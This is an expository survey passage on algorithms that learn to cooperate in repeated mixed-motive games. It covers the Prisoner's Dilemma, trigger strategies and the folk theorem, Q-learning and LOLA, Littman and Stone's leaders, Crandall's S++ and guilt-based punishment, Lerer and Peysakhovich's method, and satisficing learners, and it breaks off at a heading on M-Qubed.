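# Learning to cooperate in partly competitive games: algorithms for self-interested learners

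## What makes cooperation possible, and hard to learn, in a repeated game

Research on learning to cooperate in partly competitive games draws on game theory and machine learning. It studies algorithms that change their behaviour to raise their own payoff, and that meet the same partner many times in situations where both would do better by cooperating than by fighting. Game theorists call such a situation a mixed-motive game, because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Chess is not a mixed-motive game, because one side's win is the other's loss, and neither is carrying a table together, because both people share a single goal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver in busy traffic who needs to cross several lanes. Another driver will make room only if the first will move along and not stay in the gap. Both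 can gain, but the second driver has to rely on the first to keep moving, and the first could stay in the gap instead.

Two standard learning algorithms often settle into fighting when they play a repeated game in which lasting cooperation would leave both better off. Two lines of work address this problem. In one, Jacob Crandall and colleagues built a series of learners (M-Qubed, S++ and S#) that use their experience of a partner to decide when to cooperate and when to punish. The other includes LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. A LOLA learner changes its own strategy so as to steer how its partner's strategy changes.

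### A single round

The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 5 and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more either way, so two players who each make the better choice get 1 apiece when they could have had 3 by cooperating. To reason this way, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes.

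Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its strategy alone, and it is the only one in a single round. Its payoff of 1 is also each player's maximin value, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee itself whatever the partner does. A player therefore has no reason to accept a bargain that gives it less than 1. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over their maximin values. Mutual cooperation gives each player a gain of 2, so the product is 4. Taking turns at defecting gives each an average of 2.5, a gain of 1.5, so the product is only 2.25. The bargaining solution here is mutual cooperation, as one would expect. The concept matters more in games with many ways to share a surplus, where it is often unclear what "cooperating" means, as Baumann (2022) points out in *Cooperative Artificial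 Intelligence*.

Baumann also separates two motives for defecting, both present in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed is the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator (here 5 − 3 = 2), and fear is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a defector (here 1 − 0 = 1).

Chicken involves greed without fear. A player gains by defecting only if the partner yields, and if neither yields, both get the worst payoff. Two learners therefore have to settle which of them yields, or learn to both yield.

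| Chicken | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In the Stag Hunt, players have reason to defect out of fear but not greed. No outcome gives a player a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, but a player who cooperates alone gets 0, while defecting guarantees at least 1. Learners can therefore cooperate without a threat of retaliation if each is confident enough that its partner will cooperate too.

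| Stag Hunt | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

### Many rounds

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game for many rounds and can react to earlier rounds. A player's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and "my partner has just defected" can be one of those situations.

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times, and John Nash sent Flood and Dresher comments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash distinguished between a game with a known last round and one without. If both players know that round 100 is the last, defecting in it can't affect later play, so both defect. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens in round 99, they also defect in round 99, and the same reasoning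 applies back to round 1. The argument doesn't work if there is no known last round. The discount factor d is the weight of a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. Nash saw that d can equally stand for a fixed probability that another round follows.

Now let both players follow a trigger strategy, one that plays its part of an agreed outcome and punishes the partner for deviating. The agreed outcome is mutual cooperation and the punishment is to defect for ever. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, which is worth

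3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d).

A player who defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

If d is the chance of another round, cooperation holds when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, so d must be at least 1/2. A player would also carry out the threat to defect for ever, because defecting is the best reply to a partner who will always defect.

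*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the general condition as d ≥ g/(1 + g), where g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. With the payoffs above, g = (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 would cut g to 1/3 and the minimum d to 1/4.

All this assumes that the partner plays the trigger strategy. Kasberger and colleagues also consider a player who is unsure whether it faces a trigger player or one who always defects. When their formula is applied to these payoffs, cooperation at the threshold d = 1/2 breaks even only if the player is certain of facing a trigger player. The probability needed to break even falls to 1/2 at d = 0.6 and to 1/17 at d = 0.9.

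Mutual cooperation is one case of a general result called the folk theorem. If some pattern of play gives each player an average payoff above its maximin value, then some Nash equilibrium yields those same average payoffs, provided the players are patient enough. The proof works as above, with each player threatening to hold the other to its maximin value if it deviates.

The theorem also implies that a repeated game has very many equilibria, some of them unattractive. Suppose the row player cooperates in every round while the column player alternates between cooperating and defecting. Row averages 1.5 and column 4. Row would prefer mutual cooperation, but 1.5 is still more than the 1 it would get from permanent mutual defection. Once d reaches about 0.85, the threat of permanent defection is therefore enough to keep row cooperating, and this lopsided arrangement is an equilibrium too. Permanent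 mutual defection is an equilibrium at every d. A player can't avoid choosing among equilibria by finding a strategy that is best against everybody, because a partner who always cooperates rewards defection, while a trigger player rewards cooperation. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) treats this as a central dilemma of learning in repeated games.

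Many interactions can be modelled as stochastic games, in which each round consists of several moves through changing situations. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012) uses boards on which two players walk towards goals worth 100 points, usually losing 1 point per step. The round ends as soon as either player arrives, so both can score only by arriving together. The folk theorem carries over to such games, but no single move amounts to cooperating. A learner can reward or punish its partner only after discovering one sequence of steps that lets the partner arrive too and another that prevents the partner from arriving.

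### How two standard learners update

A naive learner treats its partner's policy as fixed when it updates its own. The basic forms of Q-learning and policy-gradient learning both work this way.

A Q-learner keeps a table with one entry for each combination of situation and action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted payoff from taking action a in situation s and choosing as well as possible from then on. If the situation is the pair of moves in the previous round, the Prisoner's Dilemma has four situations and the table eight entries. Most of the time the learner takes the action with the highest entry, and now and then it picks one at random, to find out about actions it has neglected. After each round it changes the one entry it has just used:

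new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (payoff + d × highest Q in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. Suppose α = 0.15, d = 0.9, and the entry for defecting after mutual cooperation is 20. The learner defects, earns 5 and reaches a situation whose best entry is 10. The new evidence is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so the entry drops to 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 14 = 19.1.

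A policy-gradient learner adjusts the policy itself, which it stores as a set of numbers θ, for instance the probability of cooperating in each situation. It plays for a while, estimates which small change in θ would raise its total payoff, and takes a step in that direction. In effect it makes actions that came before high payoffs more likely and actions that came before low payoffs less likely. In the notation of Foerster and colleagues, V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is the first learner's expected total payoff given both policies, and the update is

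new θ₁ = old θ₁ + step size × (slope of V₁ in θ₁, with θ₂ held fixed).

The naivety lies in holding θ₂ fixed.

### Why they miss cooperation

Cooperation is hard to learn partly because the partner changes while the learner learns. Q-learning's table is guaranteed to converge to the values of the best policy in a fixed environment with enough exploration, but a partner that also learns makes the environment change. With d = 0.9, the correct value of cooperating after mutual defection is 9 against a partner who always defects, since the learner gets 0 now and at best 1 a round afterwards. If the partner has meanwhile switched to tit-for-tat, copying the learner's last move, the correct value is 27, because one unrewarded act of cooperation lets the learner get 3 a round from then on. But the learner tries that action only in its occasional random moves, and each try shifts the table entry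 by only a fraction of the gap. The partner learns from the same rounds, meets mostly defection, and may go back to defecting before the learner has adjusted.

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) points out that such pairs of learners can cycle or behave chaotically. It also proves that Q-learners or gradient learners that remember enough rounds, and start close enough to a suitable equilibrium, stay with it or converge to its play with high probability. Such equilibria come close to almost every payoff pair that the folk theorem allows, including mutual cooperation and lopsided bargains. Learning therefore doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players reach. Much depends on where they start, and the paper leaves open how large a region of starting points leads to cooperation.

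Lack of memory is a separate obstacle. A learner that ignores the past can adjust only its overall probability of cooperating. It cannot respond to what its partner did, so it cannot play tit-for-tat, which needs one round of memory. If one of two such learners cooperates with probability q, the other earns 3q a round by cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q by defecting. Defecting earns 1 + q more whatever q is, so every improving step lowers the probability of cooperation. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) reports that two older learning rules, fictitious play (best-respond to the partner's past frequencies) and regret learning (shift towards actions that would have done better), also necessarily converge to defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kasberger and colleagues cite studies in which Q-learners without memory cooperated anyway, but those learners cannot have been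 rewarding or punishing each other.

Memory lets players reciprocate, but learners that make short-sighted improvements can still lose cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) show this in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, using a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. A policy consists of two probabilities, that of cooperating after the partner cooperated and that of cooperating after the partner defected. The difference between the partner's two probabilities, r, measures how strongly the partner reciprocates. One more act of cooperation loses the learner c and brings back b × r, so cooperating more raises its payoff only if r exceeds c/b. If c is half of b, r must exceed 0.5. A partner who cooperates 70% of the time after cooperation and 40% after defection has r = 0.3, so the learner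 gets back only 0.6 of each point it gives up by cooperating. If a partner's two probabilities are drawn at random, the chance that r exceeds 0.5 is only one in eight. Against the other partners, the learner gains by cooperating less after either move. Its policy moves towards never cooperating, where its own r is zero, and the partner then has no reason to cooperate either.

The slope points the wrong way because it leaves out how the partner will respond to the learner's change. Foerster and colleagues ran 50 pairs of naive learners that could remember the last round. The learners mostly defected, and their average payoff was close to that of mutual defection in this version of the game. Noisy estimates cannot explain this result because the learners had exact slopes to follow. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes such short-sighted training as typical.

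Self-interested learners can avoid permanent defection in a large population. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each improving its payoff against the whole population at once. When all learned at the same rate, the population converged to permanent defection, but when rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, it approached a policy that almost always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections, with payoffs close to the best possible. Slow learners made this possible because some started out highly reciprocal and stayed that way after the fast learners had stopped forgiving, which gave the others a reason to cooperate again. This offers little help to a learner with a single partner, though. Random noise in the updates also kept a population with equal rates out of permanent defection, but two noisy learners playing only each other still ended in mutual defection.

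### What "self-interested" rules out

One way to encourage cooperation is to add the partner's payoff to the learner's reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to the learner, a lone defection by either player 5, and mutual defection 2, so cooperating is best whatever the partner does. Baumann notes that a planner who can hand out unlimited rewards can make any game fully cooperative by adding the sum of the other players' rewards to each player's own. Wolfe and Plotkin list a milder form, which gives some weight to the group's average payoff, among the known remedies for gradient learning.

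These methods solve a different problem, that of someone who sets every player's rewards. This is close to what Dafoe and colleagues call the perspective of a social planner, as opposed to that of an individual. Someone who builds only one player can't set the partner's reward. Against a partner who always defects, a learner with the combined reward would count 5 for cooperating and 2 for defecting, so it would keep cooperating, earning 0 a round itself while the partner earned 5. A self-interested learner gives no weight to the partner's payoff, though it may use what it knows about that payoff to judge which bargains the partner will accept and which punishments will hurt. It cooperates as long as it expects to earn more that way.

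## Choosing an outcome to aim for and a punishment that protects it

A player who wants lasting cooperation needs an outcome to aim for and a response to a partner who departs from it. Tit-for-tat combines the two in one rule, which is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's previous move. It became famous through Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) attribute its popularity to four properties: it cooperates with partners who return cooperation, lets defectors gain little, can return to cooperating after a defection, and is easy for a partner to understand.

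Tit-for-tat's threat is weaker than the threat to defect for ever. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, because tit-for-tat retaliates in the round when the partner returns to cooperation. Alternating is worth 5/(1 − d²), and steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when 3(1 + d) ≥ 5, so d must be at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 under permanent punishment. At d = 0.6, alternating is worth about 7.8, cooperating 7.5 and defecting in every round 6.5, so the partner would cooperate under the threat of permanent defection but alternate against tit-for-tat.

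Tit-for-tat limits how far the partner can get ahead. The partner gains 5 points on it only by defecting in a round when tit-for-tat cooperates. Before doing so again, the partner has to give those points back by cooperating in a round when tit-for-tat defects. Over a long game the two average payoffs are therefore equal, whatever the partner does, but they can be equally bad. When tit-for-tat plays a permanent defector, both average 1. More generally, a player using what is called a zero-determinant strategy can enforce a linear relation between the two payoffs alone, without the partner's cooperation. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) points out that such a relation can shape the partner's incentives, but that theorists understand it less well when players discount the future or have long memories.

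### Offers to a partner that learns

In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, Littman and Stone (2001) extended the idea behind tit-for-tat to other games. They call a learner a follower if it looks for the best reply to whatever its partner does, as a Q-learner does. A leader chooses its play with the follower's reply in mind.

Their leader strategy Godfather starts from a pair of actions that gives both players more than their maximin values. It plays its own part of the pair in the first round and after any round in which the partner played its part. After any other move by the partner, it plays the action that holds the partner to its maximin value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with mutual cooperation as the chosen pair, Godfather is tit-for-tat. In Chicken, it punishes by defecting, even though it gets the worst payoff itself if the partner defects too.

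Bully plays the same action every round, whatever the partner does. It chooses the action that gives it the highest payoff when the partner makes its best single-round reply. In Chicken that action is defection, because the partner's best reply is to yield. With the payoffs in the previous section, Bully gets 4 and the partner 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the partner's best single-round reply to either action is to defect, so Bully can do no better than defect too. An unequal deal in that game requires a strategy that reacts to the partner. Crandall later also used the name Bully for a strategy of this kind, the leader whose target gives it the highest payoff.

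Littman and Stone paired each leader with Q-learners for 30,000 rounds, averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 and repeated this 100 times. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two Q-learners that remembered their own last move averaged 1.20. Godfather averaged 2.95 with the same kind of Q-learner, almost the full payoff for mutual cooperation. Most of the gap came from the learner's random moves, which were one in ten. Godfather averaged only 1.38 with a Q-learner that remembered nothing, because such a learner can't connect a punishment with the move that caused it.

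The best offer depends on the game and the partner. In a mild version of Chicken, where yielding to a defector still earned 1.5, Bully averaged 3.37 against the Q-learners and Godfather averaged between 2.85 and 2.95. But Bully does well only if its partner adjusts. Two Bullies in Chicken would both defect for ever, and Littman and Stone remark that two clever players would each put off learning for as long as possible, hoping the other gives way.

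### Finding the candidate outcomes

Someone has to choose Godfather's target, which is easy when the game is a table with four cells but not when each round consists of many moves. In *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming* (Crandall, 2015), the algorithm computes a range of targets from the description of the game, using a method from Munoz de Cote and Littman.

To choose the outcome, we imagine a single planner who controls both players. The planner weights the first player's payoff by w, a number between 0 and 1, and the second player's by 1 − w, then looks for the joint plan with the highest weighted sum. In one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a joint plan is one cell of the table, and the sums are as follows.

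| Joint action | Payoffs | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the first player cooperates | 0, 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the second player cooperates | 5, 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The planner chooses (0, 5) at w = 0.1, (3, 3) at w = 0.5 and (5, 0) at w = 0.9. Mutual cooperation has the highest weighted sum for every w between 0.4 and 0.6. Mutual defection never does, because mutual cooperation gives both players more. In general, no other plan can give one player more than the planner's choice does without giving the other less.

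With several moves to a round, the planner has to look ahead. The value of a joint action a in situation s is

Qʷ(s, a) = w × (first player's payoff) + (1 − w) × (second player's payoff) + expected value of the next situation,

where the value of a situation is the highest Qʷ available there. This is an ordinary planning problem, known as a Markov decision process. With one planner in charge of both players there is no partner left to predict, and standard methods solve the problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the game.

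Crandall's method adds outcomes in which the players alternate between two of these plans from round to round. Alternating between (0, 5) and (5, 0) gives each player 2.5 on average. Alternating between (3, 3) and (5, 0) gives (4, 1.5), the lopsided arrangement from the previous section. The second player still has reason to accept this if the first can hold it to 1. It has no reason to accept (5, 0) on its own, so that outcome is useful only when alternated with another. Crandall leaves out cycles of more than two rounds because partners would find them hard to recognise.

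The method selects up to five of these candidates as targets. One is the egalitarian outcome, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their maximin values. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is (3, 3), the same as the Nash bargaining solution. In other games the two can differ, and players may disagree about which is fair. Two more targets each give one player its highest payoff among the candidates that still give the other at least its maximin value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma these are (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 4). The method picks the last two for variety, choosing payoffs as far as possible from the others. Each target becomes the offer of one trigger strategy, and S++, described in a later section, learns which offer to make.

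Munoz de Cote and Littman's own algorithm, FolkEgal, uses the planner to find only the egalitarian outcome. It begins with the two extreme plans, w = 1 and w = 0, then finds the weight at which they tie and solves the planning problem again with that weight. The new plan replaces whichever old plan favours the same player, and the search repeats. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the extreme plans have payoffs (5, 0) and (0, 5), they tie at w = 0.5, and the first search step finds (3, 3). In larger games, each step at least halves the area in which the answer can lie, so ten times the accuracy takes about seven more steps. If the equal-gain point falls between two plans, the players alternate between them in the proportion that equalises their gains.

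Both methods require the players to know both sets of payoffs in advance. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* drops this requirement for games with one move per round. When two copies of its algorithm play each other and estimate random payoffs as they go, each player's total shortfall from the egalitarian payoff over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3). The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better. The average shortfall per round falls with the cube root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth can take a thousand times as many rounds, which is slow for a player who hopes to reach an understanding within a few dozen.

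### How long to punish

A player who defects forever after one deviation also gives up the gains from later cooperation. Crandall's trigger strategies, described in *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018), end the punishment sooner. The leader responds to a deviation with the play that minimizes the partner's best achievable payoff, and stops once the partner's total payoff since the deviation is below what the partner would have earned by keeping to the deal.

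In the Prisoner's Dilemma with (3, 3) as the target, a partner who defects once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In each punished round it gets at most 1 instead of 3, a loss of at least 2. After one punished round it can have a total of 5 + 1 = 6, the same as from two rounds of cooperation. After two it can have at most 7, compared with 9 from three rounds of cooperation. The leader therefore has to punish for two rounds to leave the partner strictly worse off.

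*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) implements this with a counter called guilt, which starts at zero. After a deviation, the leader adds the partner's payoff to the counter, subtracts the average payoff the partner would have received under the deal, and adds a small margin, 0.5 on the scale used here. While the counter is above zero, the leader punishes and keeps updating it in the same way, but without the margin. The counter never drops below zero. A single defection raises it to 5 − 3 + 0.5 = 2.5. One punished round lowers it to 0.5, and the next lowers it to zero. Without the margin, punishment would end after one round, and the partner would have lost nothing by defecting. A partner who cooperates during the first punished round gets 0, which clears the counter at once, but it earns 5 points over the two rounds instead of the 6 it would have earned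 by cooperating in both.

The counter doesn't discount later payoffs, so it suits patient partners best. A fixed punishment of two rounds deters defection if 2d + 2d² is at least 2, so the partner's discount factor d must be about 0.62 or more.

A less generous offer needs a longer punishment. Suppose the leader's target is (4, 1.5) and the partner defects in a round when the leader cooperates. The partner gets 5 instead of its average of 1.5, which raises the counter to 4. Holding the partner to 1 lowers its payoff by only 0.5 a round, so the leader has to punish for eight rounds, averaging 3 less in each than under the deal. The partner also needs enough memory to learn that accepting such a deal is its best reply. Crandall's 2014 version never makes this offer, because a partner that considers only the last round can't learn this. Later versions do make such offers.

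Even under the fair deal, the leader loses many points by punishing. It earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 over the round of the defection and the two rounds of punishment, when cooperation would have earned it 9. The partner earns only 2 points less than it would have by cooperating. In games where several punishments would deter the partner, the leader can look for one that loses it fewer points. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues compute the behaviour that gives the punisher the highest score while still punishing the other player sufficiently.

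### The method in a larger game

Crandall's microgrid game shows why a learner might need methods this elaborate. Each round is a simulated day in which two players share a limited supply of electricity. Each player has ten tasks, each with a time window, a power requirement and a value. The players can store up to five units of unused electricity until the end of the day. If they try to use more than is available, a blackout empties the store, and every player who tried to run a task in that hour loses 2 points. The game has 2,033 different situations, each defined by the hour, the stored electricity and the tasks currently open.

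The most valuable tasks can run only if the other player holds back. Player 1 has a task worth 20.2 in the last hour of the day, but can run it only if Player 2 has just passed up one worth 5.7. Player 2 has a task worth 22.2 early in the morning, but there is enough power for it only if Player 1 delays one of its own tasks until hour 6.

With a weight of 0.1 on Player 1's payoff, the planner finds a plan worth 11.3 to Player 1 and 40.0 to Player 2. With a weight of 0.3, it finds one worth 36.8 and 32.7. Compared with the first plan, the second lowers Player 2's payoff by 7.3 and raises Player 1's by 25.5. Alternating between the two is another possible compromise, averaging 24.05 for Player 1 and 36.35 for Player 2, but its total is smaller than the second plan's. Apart from scale, the choices resemble those in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in that some deals are roughly equal and others favour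 one side.

The threats carry over too. If Player 2 runs the task worth 5.7 one evening, Player 1 can use the electricity before hour 6 the next morning, depriving Player 2 of a task worth 22.2. Learners that consider only the current situation can't carry out this plan, because it depends on what happened the day before. Crandall paired each of two such learners with a copy of itself. One built a model of its partner's habits and planned against it, and the other was CFR, a regret-minimising method from computer poker. In both pairings, neither player ran its most valuable task.

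Departures from the plan are common and often harmless in a game like this. Under Crandall's rule, the leader therefore starts a punishment only if the partner's departure has lowered the leader's expected payoff and the round is heading for a total below the leader's aspiration level. That level starts at the egalitarian payoff and then follows a running average of what the leader has earned.

### Tit-for-tat from two trained policies

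Crandall's method requires a list of situations and the probabilities of moving between them. Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted to play games that a neural network receives only as images. They also changed when punishment happens. Their player meets its partner for one long game, with no later rounds, so it has to respond to defection during that game.

Before the game, two copies of a learner train together twice. In one run, each copy receives the sum of both players' payoffs, which produces a pair of cooperative policies. In the other, each copy receives only its own payoff, which produces a pair of selfish policies. The summed reward is used only to find out how to cooperate in a game where no move is labeled as cooperative. When the player later meets a stranger, it uses the cooperative policy only under certain conditions.

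During the game, the player compares each of the partner's moves with the move the cooperative policy would have made. If they differ, it simulates many continuations from each of the two moves, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average payoff is an estimate of what the partner gained by deviating. The player keeps a running total of these gains and switches to the selfish policy once the total passes a threshold. It then runs more simulations to find how many moves the punishment must last for the partner's loss to exceed its gain multiplied by a safety factor. After that many moves, the player returns to cooperating.

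Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that this works under ideal conditions, where the policies and values are exact and the punishment can be severe enough to deter defection. Then even a partner who knows everything about the player does best by cooperating whenever the player is cooperating.

They tested the method in Coins, a game in which two players move around a small board. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players trained selfishly took every coin, while players trained to cooperate took only coins of their own colour. The table compares four ways of playing.

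| Way of playing Coins | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff against a selfish player, compared with playing selfishly | What the partner gains by cooperating and not playing selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich's method | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Permanent punishment after any unexpected move | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Their method was the only one of the four that made cooperation the better choice for the partner. The player in the last row, which Lerer and Peysakhovich adapted from Munoz de Cote and Littman, did no better than a selfish one. It treated any unexpected move as a defection, even a step toward the same coin by another route, and never cooperated again. Measuring the partner's gain avoids this error, because a harmless detour gains the partner nothing. The ranking was the same in a version of the video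 game Pong where the player who scored earned 1 point and the other player lost 2. Cooperative players there hit the ball gently back and forth.

An untrained selfish learner in Coins also learned to cooperate when paired with a fixed player using this method, but it learned to take every coin when paired with a fixed cooperative player. Lerer and Peysakhovich tried to repeat this in Pong, but their training algorithm was unstable there.

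Two assumptions limit where the result applies. The method treats the highest total payoff as the cooperative outcome. This is reasonable in symmetric games such as these, but in games where it isn't, the designer has to choose another target. The method also assumes that any two cooperative policies are compatible and divide the gains in the same way. Otherwise, two players could both be cooperating by their own standards and still each judge that the other is cheating.

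### Mistakes and partners that do not respond

If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, while the first copies the other's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 a round. A second accident can either restore cooperation or leave both defecting, earning 1 each a round until another accident.

Forgiveness shortens such feuds. Suppose each player forgives a defection with probability f. The feud ends the first time either player forgives, which at f = 1/3 happens after two retaliations on average. But a very patient partner who defects once gains 2 and then expects to lose only 3 × (1 − f), so occasional defection becomes profitable if f exceeds 1/3. Permanent defectors benefit too. At f = 1/3, a permanent defector averages 2.33 and the forgiving player 0.67, whereas both would average 1 if the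 forgiving player used plain tit-for-tat.

The more elaborate methods face the same trade-off. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, a higher threshold makes the player less likely to punish by mistake when its estimate is poor, but lets the partner take more before being punished. A persistent defector can also exploit the player each time the player returns to cooperating, which helps explain the loss of 16 points in Coins. In Crandall's method, the aspiration level falls after a run of bad rounds, and the leader then tolerates deviations it would have punished earlier.

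No setting of the punishment helps if the partner can't or won't learn from it. Crandall ran 500-round microgrid games between ten algorithms, including FolkEgal, and also paired each with a copy of itself. Two copies of FolkEgal averaged 33.3 points a day each, against 17.6 for two copies of CFR. Against the five weakest algorithms, FolkEgal's average fell to 12.8, while CFR earned 20.1. FolkEgal still did well in simulated populations where the more successful algorithms spread, especially when interactions were short, because the partners it handled badly died out. A player can't count on that if it has to deal with whichever partner turns up. FolkEgal makes the same offer and the same threat however the partner responds. It never tries another deal or settles for a best reply to what the partner actually does.

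## Learning to cooperate from one's own payoffs

FolkEgal and Crandall's trigger strategies require advance knowledge of the game, including the partner's payoff for each outcome. A learner can do without much of this information if it finds out by trial and error which of its own actions yield high payoffs. But cooperation often yields low payoffs at first, so the learner has to keep trying it until the partner cooperates too.

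### Keeping what is good enough

One answer is to accept an action that is good enough instead of looking for the best one, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. The learner has an aspiration level, the average payoff it currently regards as good enough. If its last payoff was at least that high, it repeats its action. Otherwise it picks at random among all its actions, including the one it has just played. After each round the aspiration moves a little towards the payoff:

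new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × payoff,

where λ is slightly below 1, for example 0.99. Crandall and Goodrich (2008), in *Satisficing Multi-Agent Learning*, call this rule the S-algorithm. The learner doesn't have to see the partner's moves or payoffs, or even know that it has a partner.

Suppose two such learners play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both aspirations lie between 1 and 3. Mutual cooperation is then the only outcome that satisfies both. If only one player defects, it defects again while the other chooses at random, so it takes two rounds on average to reach mutual defection. After mutual defection, both choose at random, and one time in four both cooperate. Once they do, they keep cooperating, and their aspirations rise towards 3 without passing it. If x is the expected number of rounds from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, then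 x = 1 + x/4 + (x + 2)/2, so x = 8.

The outcome depends on the starting aspirations, because mutual defection also satisfies the players once both aspirations are at or below 1. If both start at 0.5 and make their first moves at random, they cooperate from the start one time in four and otherwise almost always end up defecting. Starting too high mainly slows learning. If both start at 5, no outcome satisfies both, and they keep switching outcomes, with an average payoff of about 2. With λ = 0.99, their aspirations take about 110 rounds to fall to 3. Against a partner who always defects, the same learner keeps cooperating half the time for about 220 rounds, until its aspiration falls to 1 and defecting satisfies it.

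Crandall and Goodrich proved that every two-player game with one move per round has a range of starting aspirations from which two S-algorithms are likely to reach a nearly efficient outcome, meaning that no other outcome is much better for both players. This is more likely when aspirations change more slowly. They also simulated a game in which each player divides its resources between itself and the group. S-algorithms with high starting aspirations typically learned to give everything to the group, though they did less well as the numbers of players and actions grew. Pairs of Q-learners without memory cooperated 40% of the time, and groups of ten did so 20% of the time.

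A clever partner can exploit the rule through what Crandall and Goodrich call pumping. In one of their examples, the learner can guarantee itself 2 a round by always playing the same action. The partner first lets it earn more than that, so that its aspiration rises above 2, and then stops. The learner, now dissatisfied, starts choosing at random, and a partner who can foresee its moves makes it lose 9 whenever it tries the other action. An aspiration that adjusts more slowly reduces the loss because it stays closer to the learner's long-run average payoff. To remove the problem, Crandall and Goodrich designed SALT, a version that also perturbs its aspiration and learns which levels lead to high payoffs. They prove that SALT's long-run average payoff is very likely to come close to what it could guarantee by always playing one action, whatever the partner does.

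Noisy payoffs are another difficulty. After a long spell of cooperation the aspiration is close to 3, so if payoffs vary randomly around 3, about half of them fall below it. The learner chooses at random after each low payoff, and cooperation breaks down even though nobody defected first.

Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, studies a more gradual rule. The learner keeps a probability for each action and raises the probability of the action it has just played:

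new probability = old probability + ε × φ × (1 − old probability).

Here ε is a small step size, and φ equals the payoff if the payoff meets the aspiration. If the payoff falls short, φ is smaller by an amount proportional to the shortfall, but stays above zero. An action that falls short therefore still gains probability, but more slowly, and a single unlucky payoff changes little. The aspiration changes more slowly than the probabilities, and the learner occasionally picks an action at random.

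For games with positive payoffs and limited noise, Chasparis shows that a simpler process with finitely many states describes where such learners end up in the long run. The result holds for any number of players and actions, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation. Chasparis wants the learners to reach Nash equilibria of the single-round game, and mutual defection is the only one in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

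### M-Qubed: optimism with a limit on losses

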